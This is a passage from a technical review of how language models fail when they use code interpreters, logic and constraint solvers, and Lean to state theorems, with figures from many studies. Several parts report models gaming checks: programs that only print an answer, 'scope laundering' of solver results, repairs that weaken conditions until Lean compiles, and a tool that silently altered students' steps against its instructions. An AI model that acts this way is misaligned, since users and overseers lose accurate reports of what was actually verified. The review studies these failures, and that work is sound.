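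Smaller models trained to solve competition problems often make the opposite mistake. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, had a language model review more than 32,000 solutions. In 40–60% of the wrong ones, the model's reasoning contradicted the output of its code, and in over half of these conflicts it kept its own conclusion. In one example, the problem asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned 17, which is correct, but the model had already reasoned its way to 18 and gave that as its answer. Ignoring correct output accounted for at least 15% of the wrong answers for every model and problem set tested. (This is a share of failures, so it can't be compared directly with the 35.5%, which is a share of altered outputs.)

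Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring the model's confidence as it wrote code. Their score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the model's most likely choice at each position in the code, so a few uncertain places lowered it noticeably. If the score was above a fixed threshold, their software inserted an instruction to accept the output. If it was below, the software inserted an instruction to reconsider both the reasoning and the code. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models, including the one that Bai and colleagues trained. This method can't catch every semantic error, since a model can be very confident in a program that answers the wrong question.

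Even after a model accepts a correct output, it may need further steps to reach the answer. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) varies how many steps separate a tool's output from the answer to a question about a piece of music. It reports that a single elementary step lowered some models' scores by up to 43 points. On the hardest questions, which required two steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15% and the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 86%. Music analysis differs greatly from algebra, but the result suggests having the script print the final answer in the form the question asks for.

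### Failures with a fixed set of functions

A developer can also restrict what the model may run. In *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o-mini call ready-made functions built on SymPy, such as one for solving equations and one for limits, but not write its own programs. On 100 of the hardest MATH problems, half from intermediate algebra and half from precalculus, accuracy rose from 19% without the functions to 32% with them.

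| What the model did | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignored a valid output | A function solved sin 6x + cos 4x = 0, but the model disregarded the result and made a mistake by hand |
| Chose the wrong function | It used an equation solver on a constrained optimization problem |
| Gave a function bad input | It entered an angle in degrees instead of radians |
| Handled rounding badly | The output was 5.99955 − 0.0882i and the expected answer was 6, but it answered 5.999 |
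| Lacked a suitable function | The set had nothing for geometry or for counting arrangements |
| Reached a limit of SymPy | The solver found no exact root of 9x³ − 20x = 8√2 |

The other four types were calculating by hand when a function was available, choosing an overcomplicated method, reasoning wrongly, and formatting the answer wrongly. In one case of wrong reasoning, the model was asked when no triangle could be formed but worked out when one could.

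Some of the limits were partly due to the model. With x = √2·t, the cubic in the last row becomes 9t³ − 10t − 4 = 0, which factors into (3t + 2)(3t² − 2t − 2) = 0 and so has exact roots. The model could have looked for a form that the solver handled better. A fixed set of functions prevents crashes from invented names, but it doesn't help the model choose the right calculation for a problem. It also prevents the model from writing a short program, such as a loop that counts arrangements, for a calculation that the designers left out.

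### Right answers without an argument

Sometimes the code is right, the model reports its output correctly, and the solution is still inadequate because the problem called for an argument. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this tool-induced myopia, meaning that a model with a code interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the code can compute. It may check some cases instead of proving a claim, or stop as soon as the code returns a plausible number.

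One example asks how many squares a chess piece can visit on a 7 × 7 board without repeating any, if it starts in a corner and moves one square in any direction except straight up or down. o4-mini gave the right answer, 43. To show that a longer path is impossible, it mentioned a "sharper" counting argument but never gave it, and it suggested a computer search to find a path of 43 squares. The missing argument is that every move changes the column by one, so the path alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 squares, so the path can include at most 22 squares from the odd columns, for a total of 43.

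In another example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. It tested starting numbers up to a limit, found the three correct sets, and wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". Code could have proved that there are no others by solving 45 quadratic equations in the starting number, one for each way to choose the pairs and which product equals the sum of the other two.

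To measure the effect, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python to be useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without an interpreter. Apart from accuracy, they scored only solutions with a right final answer:

| Average over seven models | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
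| GPT-5 preferred this solution | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Steps of the reference solution missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Score from a model that grades each step | 76.7% | 71.1% |

With an interpreter, the models made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, but nearly all of them made more unjustified inferences and unsupported assumptions, and more often chose a fundamentally wrong strategy. The gap in reasoning between models with and without the interpreter generally widened as the number of interpreter calls rose from 0–3 to 4–7 and 8–11, with some reversals at 12 or more, where there were few solutions. Difficulty could explain part of this trend, because models probably make more calls on problems that are harder to argue in full.

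The results also varied widely between models. o4-mini gained 19.3 points in accuracy and Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5, while the other five models changed by between −1.3 and 4.4 points. In the direct comparison, GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with the interpreter for only these two models, although the difference for o4-mini was tiny. Their other two reasoning scores fell, but that might partly be because they solved harder problems with the interpreter, which then counted towards those scores.

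Most of these measurements depend on GPT-5 as a judge. It selected the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and classified the errors, and it was also one of the seven models under test. It saw each pair of solutions in random order, so a consistent preference is reasonable evidence that the written solutions differ. But a preference doesn't establish that either solution is a valid proof, or that the model failed to find a missing argument rather than leaving it out. The count of missing steps is also imperfect, because a valid solution that takes a different route will lack some of the reference solution's steps. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 40 problems themselves. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76% of the sampled problems for which it had judged Python useful but not sufficient.

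A different, smaller model grades the steps, and its scores are hard to understand on their own. It gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0% and GPT-5 57.5% when they worked without the interpreter, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read ten solutions from each model themselves, choosing the worst-looking ones that had correct answers but poor marks from both GPT-5 and the step-grading model. They found myopia in 38 of the 70 solutions (54.3%). Because they chose solutions likely to show myopia, the overall rate could be far lower.

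They tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was to add a sentence telling the model to treat code results only as hints. GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with this sentence to those written without it 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second remedy, which worked better, was to train the model on pairs of solutions, one with a fuller argument and one that relied on the code. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%, but the score for individual steps fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

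### Problems that models solve only with code

Code saves models some arithmetic and also lets them solve problems that they otherwise can't, which may make up for the thinner arguments. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove mathematically that such problems exist. Suppose the answer is the m-bit output of a function that behaves as if it were random. A model that can run the function gets the answer at once, while a model that can't has to guess, with a 2⁻ᵐ chance of being right. Few competition problems are like this, however.

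Their argument about length is more relevant in practice. A short loop can cover far more cases than a model can write out in one answer, so a model that can't run code can't use some methods, even if it can explain how they work.

Lin and Xu tested this with Qwen3-8B on 512 very hard competition problems, making 256 attempts at each. The model solved 15.4% of the problems (about 79) only with code and 1.8% (about 9) only without it. The version with code had received extra training, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the interpreter. But Bai and colleagues found a similar advantage for a model without such training when they only prompted it to use code. The gains in that study were minimal in geometry, where success depends more on setting up the figure correctly than on calculating.

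Code helped even on problems that seem to offer little to compute. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each problem could be solved with standard algorithms. On the lowest-rated problems, code still raised Pass@256 by about 9%. Some solutions suggest why. In one, the model guessed from a simple case that a constant was √3, tested the guess numerically in other cases, and then set out to prove it algebraically. The model learned from the output what to prove, which is almost the opposite of myopia.

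These results are compatible with those of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, because Pass@256 counts right final answers regardless of how the model justified them. Code seems clearly useful for problems that ask for a number. If the task is to prove that a claim holds in every case, a search may find the right answer but still leave the main part, the proof, undone.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that, when working with code, stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backward from the goal, while both weak and strong models divided problems into smaller parts. Adding examples of these habits to the training data improved two of three models, but the third, Qwen3-8B, did worse than with the standard training.

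## Translating problems for logic and constraint solvers

A model that writes a Python script has to interpret the problem and work out how to solve it, whereas with a solver it only has to translate the problem into the solver's notation, and the solver works out what follows. Z3, which Microsoft developed, looks for values that satisfy all of a set of constraints. Prover9 tries to derive a conclusion from premises in first-order logic, the standard notation for "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not". Clingo takes a list of rules and finds the sets of facts that are consistent with them. These programs so rarely make logical errors that a wrong answer almost always comes from the translation. They can run out of time on problems with very many combinations.

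To test whether a conclusion follows from some premises, a pipeline usually gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If nothing satisfies all of them, the conclusion must hold whenever the premises do.

Suppose a library is open on Monday, and if it is open on Tuesday, it is also open on Wednesday. It is open on at least two of these three days. Must it be closed on Tuesday? The answer is no, because it may be open on all three. A model might write this for Z3:

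```python
from z3 import Bools, Implies, PbEq, Solver

mon, tue, wed = Bools('mon tue wed')
s = Solver()
s.add(mon)
s.add(Implies(tue, wed))
s.add(PbEq([(mon, 1), (tue, 1), (wed, 1)], 2))
s.add(tue)          # can it be open on Tuesday?
print(s.check())    # unsat
```

The output `unsat` means that no schedule fits, so the model answers that the library must be closed on Tuesday. But `PbEq` requires exactly two open days. With `PbGe`, which requires at least two, Z3 prints `sat`. Z3 correctly proved that the library is closed on Tuesday, but for a slightly different puzzle.

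The word "exactly" made the constraints too strict. If the model had left out the rule about Tuesday and Wednesday, the constraints would have been too permissive, and Z3 could have returned a schedule with only Monday and Tuesday open. Anyone could see the broken rule by comparing that schedule with the puzzle, but an `unsat` result comes with no schedule to check.

### Executable rates and the choice of solver

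In Logic-LM, the 2023 system described earlier, Pan and colleagues used four solvers for five sets of problems. These are GPT-4's results before any repair, next to its accuracy when it reasoned in prose:

| Problem set | Solver | Encodings that ran | Right, of those that ran | Right in prose, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial deduction puzzles) | Pyke | 100.0% | 83.2% | 98.8% |
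| ProofWriter (artificial deduction puzzles) | Pyke | 99.0% | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | python-constraint | 100.0% | 87.6% | 75.3% |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | Prover9 | 79.9% | 80.4% | 70.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law-school admission test) | Z3 | 32.6% | 60.0% | 35.1% |

The first three sets are mostly synthetic, so their wording varies little, which probably explains why nearly 100% of the encodings ran. On PrOntoQA, every encoding ran but about one in six gave a wrong answer, so the solver method scored lower than reasoning in prose entirely because of semantic errors. On AR-LSAT, the main problem was encodings that did not run.

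Some of GPT-4's semantic errors were simple misreadings. In one ordering puzzle, it confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint `Dan > Eve`. Others came from inconsistent names, as when it wrote `WildTurkey(eastern)` where the rest of the problem needed a separate category for eastern wild turkeys. The formula is valid by itself, but a solver treats two different expressions as unrelated unless the code states that they refer to the same thing.

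The executable rate also depends on the solver. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, gave models the same problems to translate for different solvers, with one worked example and almost no repair. On FOLIO, 40% of GPT-4o's translations ran in Z3 and 84% in Prover9, whose input looks much more like textbook logic. Across all the problems, GPT-4o got 36% right with Z3 and 66.5% with Prover9. Among only the translations that ran, however, 90% were right in Z3 and 79% in Prover9. One likely reason is that a Z3 program has to declare every name before using it, so a misspelled name stops the program, while Prover9 treats it as a new category and keeps running.

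No solver was best for every model. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o did better with Prover9 and Gemini 1.0 Pro did much better with Z3 (91% against 62.5% on the version in which a statement can be unknown). Pyke could not handle FOLIO because it cannot express "either A or B but not both". Small syntax errors can matter as much as the choice of solver. When Lam and colleagues reran an older experiment with GPT-3.5, the share of programs that ran fell from 99% to 20% because the model had started omitting a closing bracket in Z3's `ForAll`.

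More recent models have less trouble with such formats. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash successfully translated 99% of the LogicalDeduction problems on its first pass, though AR-LSAT remained harder. A survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), concludes that frontier reasoning models translate into logic well with only a simple prompt to think step by step. It treats checking a translation's meaning as a different and harder problem than checking its syntax.

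### Which mistakes software can repair

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common ways to mistranslate a sentence into logic, such as writing "and" for "if ... then", losing a "not", confusing "some" with "every", and reversing an implication. Part of the list comes from a 2008 analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by students, so people learning logic make many of the same mistakes. When a problem has several sentences, a model can also invent a premise or leave one out.

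McGinness and Baumgartner, whose distinction between shallow and deep semantic errors came up earlier, wrote software to find and correct both kinds. Their puzzles are deliberately unrealistic (for example, "Each integer is not fruity"), so that a model can't answer them from general knowledge. These examples follow their repair rules:

| The puzzle | The translation | Can software repair it from the translation alone? |
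|---|---|---|
| Cats swim | `swims(cats)`, which treats "cats" as the name of one individual | Yes |
| Tom is an even number | `even(tom)`, when the other rules use `even_number` | Yes |
| Every cat swims | Everything that swims is a cat | No |
| No cat swims | Every cat swims | No |

The first two errors are shallow and the last two are deep, and a puzzle can have both kinds. In December 2023, GPT-3.5 averaged 12 shallow and 32 deep errors per 100 puzzles, Gemini Pro averaged 19 and 37, and GPT-4 averaged about 5 and 1. Most of GPT-4's few errors were repairable.

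With one example in the prompt and syntax errors repaired, GPT-3.5 solved 83% of the puzzles. Repairing shallow errors raised this to 87%, and repairing deep ones as well raised it to 98%. The 98% is not a realistic target, because the software found deep errors by comparing each rule with a correct translation from a hand-written grammar, and anyone who has such a grammar doesn't need a language model to translate. The comparison was possible only because the puzzles follow fixed sentence patterns.

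A wrong translation can also produce the right answer. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) examines 1,018 translated statements from cases where Prover9 gave the right answer, and reports 22 errors (about 2%), half of them minor. This error rate is low, but a long proof may depend on dozens of statements.

### Forcing the output to follow the grammar

A developer can prevent syntax errors instead of repairing them. Before the model chooses each piece of text, software can remove every candidate that the solver's grammar forbids at that point. If the grammar allows only `True` or `False` after an equals sign, the model must choose one of them.

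Models can make many kinds of mistakes when writing in Clingo's language, which is a form of answer set programming. For example, the language has two kinds of negation, written `-` and `not`. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT combined them into `-not(spicy(X))`, which answer set programming does not allow.

In *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, Chen (2025) tested grammar constraints on yes-or-no questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. A model wrote the relevant facts and rules in ordinary sentences. A model then translated them for Clingo, which derived the answer.

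| | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clingo, free output | 17.8% | 48.5% | 33.7% |
| Clingo, output forced to follow the grammar | 1.5% | 54.5% | 44.0% |
| Step-by-step prose | 0.6% | 60.6% | 38.8% |

(The last column is the remainder, assuming that the accuracy figures count unanswered questions as not right.)

With the constraint, missing answers nearly disappeared and accuracy rose by 6 points. But wrong answers rose by 10 points, and accuracy on answered questions fell from about 59% to 55%. Many visible failures became wrong answers that looked the same as right ones. These changes can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because Llama 2 7B did all the work in the unconstrained version, while CodeQwen1.5 7B did the translating in the constrained one. Both models are also small and old.

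Chen infers that the remaining shortfall relative to prose comes from translation, because both methods gather facts in the same way and Clingo makes no mistakes. Names were sometimes inconsistent. For example, one premise might contain "1519" and another "16th century", which Clingo can't compare. Some translations also contained words that appeared nowhere in the premises.

Another reason may be that prose can skip a step that every reader would fill in, while a solver needs that step stated. Lam and colleagues give the premise "People like Mark love bbq" and ask whether Mark is human. A person answers at once, but a solver needs a separate premise that Mark is human. A translation can therefore be faithful in every line and still omit facts that Clingo needs.

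Very small models can now write formulas with valid syntax. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) describes a system that builds each formula piece by piece as a tree, and up to 99% of its formulas had valid syntax. The improvement over an ordinary grammar constraint was largest for models with one or two billion parameters.

### Schedules and combinatorial problems

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested six models on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic grid puzzles. These problems have many interacting constraints, which is where a solver should be most useful. The models either answered directly, wrote a Python program or wrote constraints for the Z3 solver. Writing code did worse than answering directly in roughly two thirds of the 24 combinations of model and problem set. Python also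 beat Z3 in 15 of the 24. Z3 is designed for such problems, but models have seen far more ordinary Python in training.

Amonkar and colleagues sorted the programs that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for trip and meeting planning by whether they crashed, found no plan, found a wrong plan or found a right one. Few programs crashed at first, and the crashes in Z3 programs mostly came from misusing the Z3 library. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times. Revision removed most crashes and most cases with no plan. Wrong plans remained because they did not trigger revision.

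To see where the semantic errors came from, the researchers read 80 programs from Qwen3 and GPT-5 that had found no plan or a wrong one. Most of them defined a constraint incorrectly, including 95% of Qwen3's. In one, the model had treated the start of a time range as its end. Missing constraints and errors in calling the solver were much less common. (These are shares of failures, not error rates.)

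Sometimes a model solved the puzzle in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed the solution, without formalizing the problem. Some of the Python scripts for mathematics likewise contained only an answer.

Stronger models and harder problems appear in Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*. Three models wrote one program for each of 100 combinatorial problems, such as sequencing cars on an assembly line, and revised it up to four times if it crashed, broke the output format or ran too slowly. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,577 instances of the problems, with a limit of 256 seconds each. The models used plain Python, Google's OR-Tools solver called from Python, or the same solver through MiniZinc, a special language for describing constraints. The table gives the share of instances solved correctly, with the share of returned solutions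 that were right in brackets:

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4% (81.2%) | 60.6% (85.6%) | 29.1% (60.9%) |
| OR-Tools from Python | 70.2% (89.3%) | 71.6% (87.8%) | 43.9% (83.9%) |
| OR-Tools through MiniZinc | 52.2% (92.4%) | 54.4% (92.5%) | 30.0% (88.8%) |

The two strongest models solved the fewest instances with MiniZinc, but all three models' solutions were most reliable when they used it. This resembles the difference between Z3 and Prover9. MiniZinc checks the types in a program before solving anything, so it rejects some faulty programs that plain Python would run. Wang and colleagues think models score lower with MiniZinc overall because they know the language less well. Most unsolved instances timed out rather than crashed, so even a faithful translation can fail if it makes the search too slow.

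Trying to speed up the search also risked errors. When the prompt also asked for an efficient program, DeepSeek's score with OR-Tools called from Python fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, while the other two models' scores changed by less than 4 points. DeepSeek often added unproven limits on the solution. A limit that is too tight can exclude the right solution, as "exactly two" can in the library puzzle.

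The researchers also audited 750 instances in which OR-Tools, called from Python, had returned a solution that broke the real constraints. Every one came from a mistranslation:

| Cause | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|
| The model left out one or two constraints from a long description | 38% |
| The output format was ambiguous, and the model's version did not match the reference | 36% |
| The model recognized a famous problem and encoded that one instead | 16% |
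| The model misread a special value in the data, such as a zero with its own meaning | 10% |

For example, in the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer has to collect a list of goods as cheaply as possible and can skip some markets, but a model encoded it as a tour that visits every market. The percentages are less precise than 750 instances would suggest, because the instances come from only twelve problems and one misreading in one program can account for dozens of them. Some of the 36% may also be sound solutions in an unexpected format.

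Dropped constraints were the most common type of error here but were uncommon in the scheduling problems that Amonkar and colleagues studied. Longer problem descriptions probably explain part of the difference.

Checking one returned solution can miss a faulty constraint. If the library puzzle had asked only for a possible schedule, the "exactly two" version would have returned Monday and Wednesday, which is correct. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares all the solutions that a model's formula allows with all those the correct formula allows. Precision is the share of the model's solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct solutions that the model's formula allows. The library puzzle has two correct schedules. The "exactly two" version allows only one of them, so its precision is 100% and its recall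 is 50%. The version without the rule about Tuesday and Wednesday allows both correct schedules and one wrong one, so its precision is 67% and its recall is 100%.

The F1 score combines the two measures and equals 1 only if the solutions match exactly. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the best of the models tested, averaged 0.96 on logic puzzles generated from formulas, 0.79 on 18 mixed tasks such as Sudoku, and 0.32 on combinatorial problems from a constraint-programming collection. Its syntax error rates were 0%, 8% and 18%, respectively. Invalid syntax therefore explains only a small part of the low score on the combinatorial problems.

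Comparing output formats shows the same thing more clearly. On the mixed tasks, averaged over all eleven models, a format called DIMACS had the fewest syntax errors (20.5%) but an F1 score of only 0.36. CPMpy, a Python library for constraints, had 30.3% syntax errors and an F1 score of 0.58. DIMACS represents each condition as a line of numbers, such as `-1 -2 3 0`, so a model that writes 4 instead of 3 often still produces a valid line, but one that states the wrong condition.

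Recall was usually higher than precision, so the formulas tended to be too permissive. The average of 0.79 for gpt-oss-120b includes formats that a developer would have no reason to choose. With a detailed description and its best format, the model did much better, and its formulas for 16 of the 18 mixed tasks had exactly the right solutions.

### Contracts and statutes

People may disagree about what follows from a legal text, a difficulty that rarely arises with puzzles. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) used 610 pairs of statements based on real non-disclosure agreements. Each pair has a clause from an agreement and a claim that follows from the clause, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Five models translated the pairs into logic and wrote Python code for Z3, with up to three rounds of repair.

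| Model | Invalid after repair | Not classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7% | 63.2% |

"Invalid" covers missing code, code that did not run, and premises that contradict each other. Contradictory premises are a problem because anything follows from a contradiction, so Z3 would confirm every claim. Claude's code passed all these checks but misclassified about a quarter of the pairs.

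Claude's 25.5% error rate may be overstated. A separate breakdown of its wrong classifications by type adds up to only 12.0%, leaving 13.5 points unexplained, and the paper's discussion describes the 25.5% as errors in the code. For GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek, the breakdown plus the invalid share matches the error rate to within a point. Even if Claude's error rate were 12%, about one result in eight would be wrong despite an invalid rate of 0%.

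Some of these may also be debatable. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician decided the rest. In one example, a clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it, and the annotators had to judge whether the recipient may therefore use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The researchers chose "neutral" because the agreement might not state the purpose of disclosure, but a lawyer could reasonably assume that it does.

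Models also added their own assumptions. For a clause that only required each party to return materials on request, one translation included extra rules about permissions and about obligations that survive the end of the agreement. Z3 processes such rules in the same way as rules that come from the agreement.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to classify each pair from the formulas, as if they had run the solver. Claude scored 83.0% this way, compared with 74.5% for Z3. But models often reported that a claim followed or was contradicted when Z3, given the same formulas, returned "neutral". The researchers call this "scope laundering", and its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. The higher accuracy probably comes from filling gaps in the formulas with ordinary reading, which can be useful but means that a proof no longer supports the answer.

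Most users have no correct formula to compare the model's with, a problem that also affects theorem statements in Lean. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a check that doesn't need one on Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The English versions of rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original as those of rules that passed. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If the model reads "at least two" as "exactly two" in the first step, the English version will say "exactly two", and the two formulas will agree despite the error.

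## Stating theorems in Lean

Models that translate mathematics into Lean make many of the same mistakes as models that translate puzzles for solvers, and Lean catches only some of them. A Lean file contains definitions, theorem statements and proofs. Lean first checks that each statement makes sense, for example that every name exists and that no formula adds a number to a set. A statement that passes this check compiles, even if its author has put the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean then checks any proof. A complete proof that passes and uses only Lean's standard axioms establishes the theorem exactly as written. But neither check compares the theorem with the sentence the model was translating.

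Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. A faithful version could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem extreme_value (K : Set ℝ) (compact : IsCompact K)
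    (nonempty : K.Nonempty) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

The line before `sorry` means that K contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Without the condition `K.Nonempty`, the file still compiles, but the statement is false, because the empty set is compact and has no point where f could reach a maximum. The English sentence doesn't mention this condition either. Mathematicians take it for granted, so a word-for-word translation is wrong here. (Even the version above covers only sets of real numbers, while the theorem holds for compact sets in general.)

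Nobody can prove a false statement, so this mistake may be noticed when every attempt at a proof fails. Reversing the quantifiers to write `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` is worse, because x can then depend on y, and choosing x = y proves the statement immediately. A pipeline that accepts any proved statement would wrongly report that it had proved the extreme value theorem.

Other errors come from Lean's definitions. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, sets A⁻¹ = 0 when the matrix A is singular (has no inverse). *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example in which this convention changes the meaning of a theorem. The theorem says that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A model translated it almost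 literally. In Lean, however, the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition, since 0 · 0 = 0 and 0⁻¹ = 0, but doesn't contain the identity. A faithful translation has to add that every matrix in the set is invertible. The problem is easy to miss. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

### How often compiled statements are faithful

Zhang and colleagues asked models to translate 227 statements from four free university textbooks into Lean, but not to prove them. Of these statements, 97 came from algebra, 63 from topology, 48 from real analysis and 19 from complex analysis. There was no reference version because the textbooks contain no Lean code and one statement can have several faithful translations. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

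This rule was then checked against human judgment. The main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2. The third row covers Aristotle, a separate Lean system made by the company Harmonic.

| Translations that people reviewed | People agreed with the rule |
|---|---|
| 70 of the agent's accepted translations, chosen at random | 67 (95.7%) |
| All 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the rule | 54 (80.6%) |
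| 59 of Aristotle's translations, accepted or not | 54 (91.5%) |

One expert reviewed the first group, and three reviewers who did not see the models' grades judged the other two by majority vote. The rule rarely accepts an unfaithful translation, but it rejects some faithful ones. Any two reviewers agreed on 76–91% of Aristotle's translations, so the rule did about as well as another person would have.

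The agent could get a first draft from a specialized translation model, look up names in Mathlib, search the web, and run Lean and read its error messages. Of its 227 translations, 198 (87.2%) compiled and the rule accepted 131 (57.7%). The rule rejected 67 translations that compiled (29.5% of the total), and people confirmed real errors in 54 of them (23.8% of the total). Those 54 are about 27% of the translations that compiled.

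One of the 54 concerns logarithms of complex functions. In the textbook, such a function has a logarithm on a region exactly when it is never zero there and takes every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition required only that, for every loop in the region, the function's values include some loop that can shrink this way. That loop did not have to be the image of the original one. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so the second condition was always met and added nothing to the theorem.

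Seven other systems translated each statement in a single pass without tools, and their gaps ranged from 1.3 to 21.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap, but only about 29% of its translations compiled, so few could be wrong in this way. The rule accepted 10–14% of the translations from models trained specifically for this task and 5–6% from models trained to write Lean proofs. The proof-writing models often ignored the instructions and tried to prove the statement.

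### Repairs that change the meaning

To find out which tools caused the agent's errors, Zhang and colleagues ran all eight combinations of its tools on all 227 statements:

| Other tools | Compiled, no Lean feedback | Accepted, no Lean feedback | Compiled, Lean feedback | Accepted, Lean feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 19.8% | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| Drafts from the translation model | 28.6% | 24.7% | 91.2% | 53.7% |
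| Name lookup and web search | 48.0% | 35.2% | 83.3% | 58.1% |
| Both | 53.3% | 37.0% | 87.2% | 57.7% |

Averaged over the four rows, Lean's feedback raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 points and the share accepted by 27.2. The remaining 22.1 points, nearly half of the gain in compilation, were translations that compiled but had the wrong meaning. Feedback was still by far the most useful tool. On its own, it raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127, but it also raised the number that compiled with the wrong meaning from 9 to 76.

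The likely reason is that Lean's error messages only concern whether a statement compiles. A model can remove an error by expressing a condition correctly, but also by weakening or omitting it. The agent had instructions to check the meaning before finishing, but its software ended the run as soon as Lean accepted the file. When the agent already had Lean's feedback, adding name lookup and search cut the compiled failures from 76 to 57, probably because the agent more often found the Mathlib definition it needed instead of trying to state the theorem without it.

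With feedback available, the rule accepted 83% of translations from repair runs of one or two steps, but 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take more steps, so length itself may not have caused the lower acceptance rate, but a developer could still treat a long run as a warning sign.

The same kind of repair can hide a person's mistakes. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean one step at a time and reports which steps fail. They tested it in 23 sessions with Berkeley students, who wrote 137 proofs. Course experts found that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%).

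In 12 cases, the tool silently corrected the student. If a student left out a transpose and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match, Lean couldn't compile a statement about the product. The model then revised the statement until it compiled, which put the transpose back. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. Mistranslation was about eleven times as common for incorrect steps as for correct ones, so an overall error rate would understate the problem for a tool meant to find mistakes.

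LeanSide translates each Lean statement back into English and shows it to the student next to the original step. When the translation was unfaithful, the students agreed with the experts 83% of the time, although no student knew enough Lean to write a proof. This is encouraging, but the students were checking their own steps, so they knew what they had meant.

Stricter rules about what counts as a valid file don't solve the problem either. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes a system that translates theorems from research papers into Lean to check whether they are new. During development, files compiled without stating the theorem in five ways, and each fix let the next failure through:

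1. The file was empty. All five files from the first run were.
2. A definition was only a placeholder. One file defined `CongruentNumber` as `True`, which makes every number a congruent number. (A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all fractions or whole numbers.)
3. The definition was right, but the theorem was missing.
4. The theorem was there, but a definition it relied on contained `sorry`.
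5. The original theorem was an "if and only if", and the file stated only one direction.

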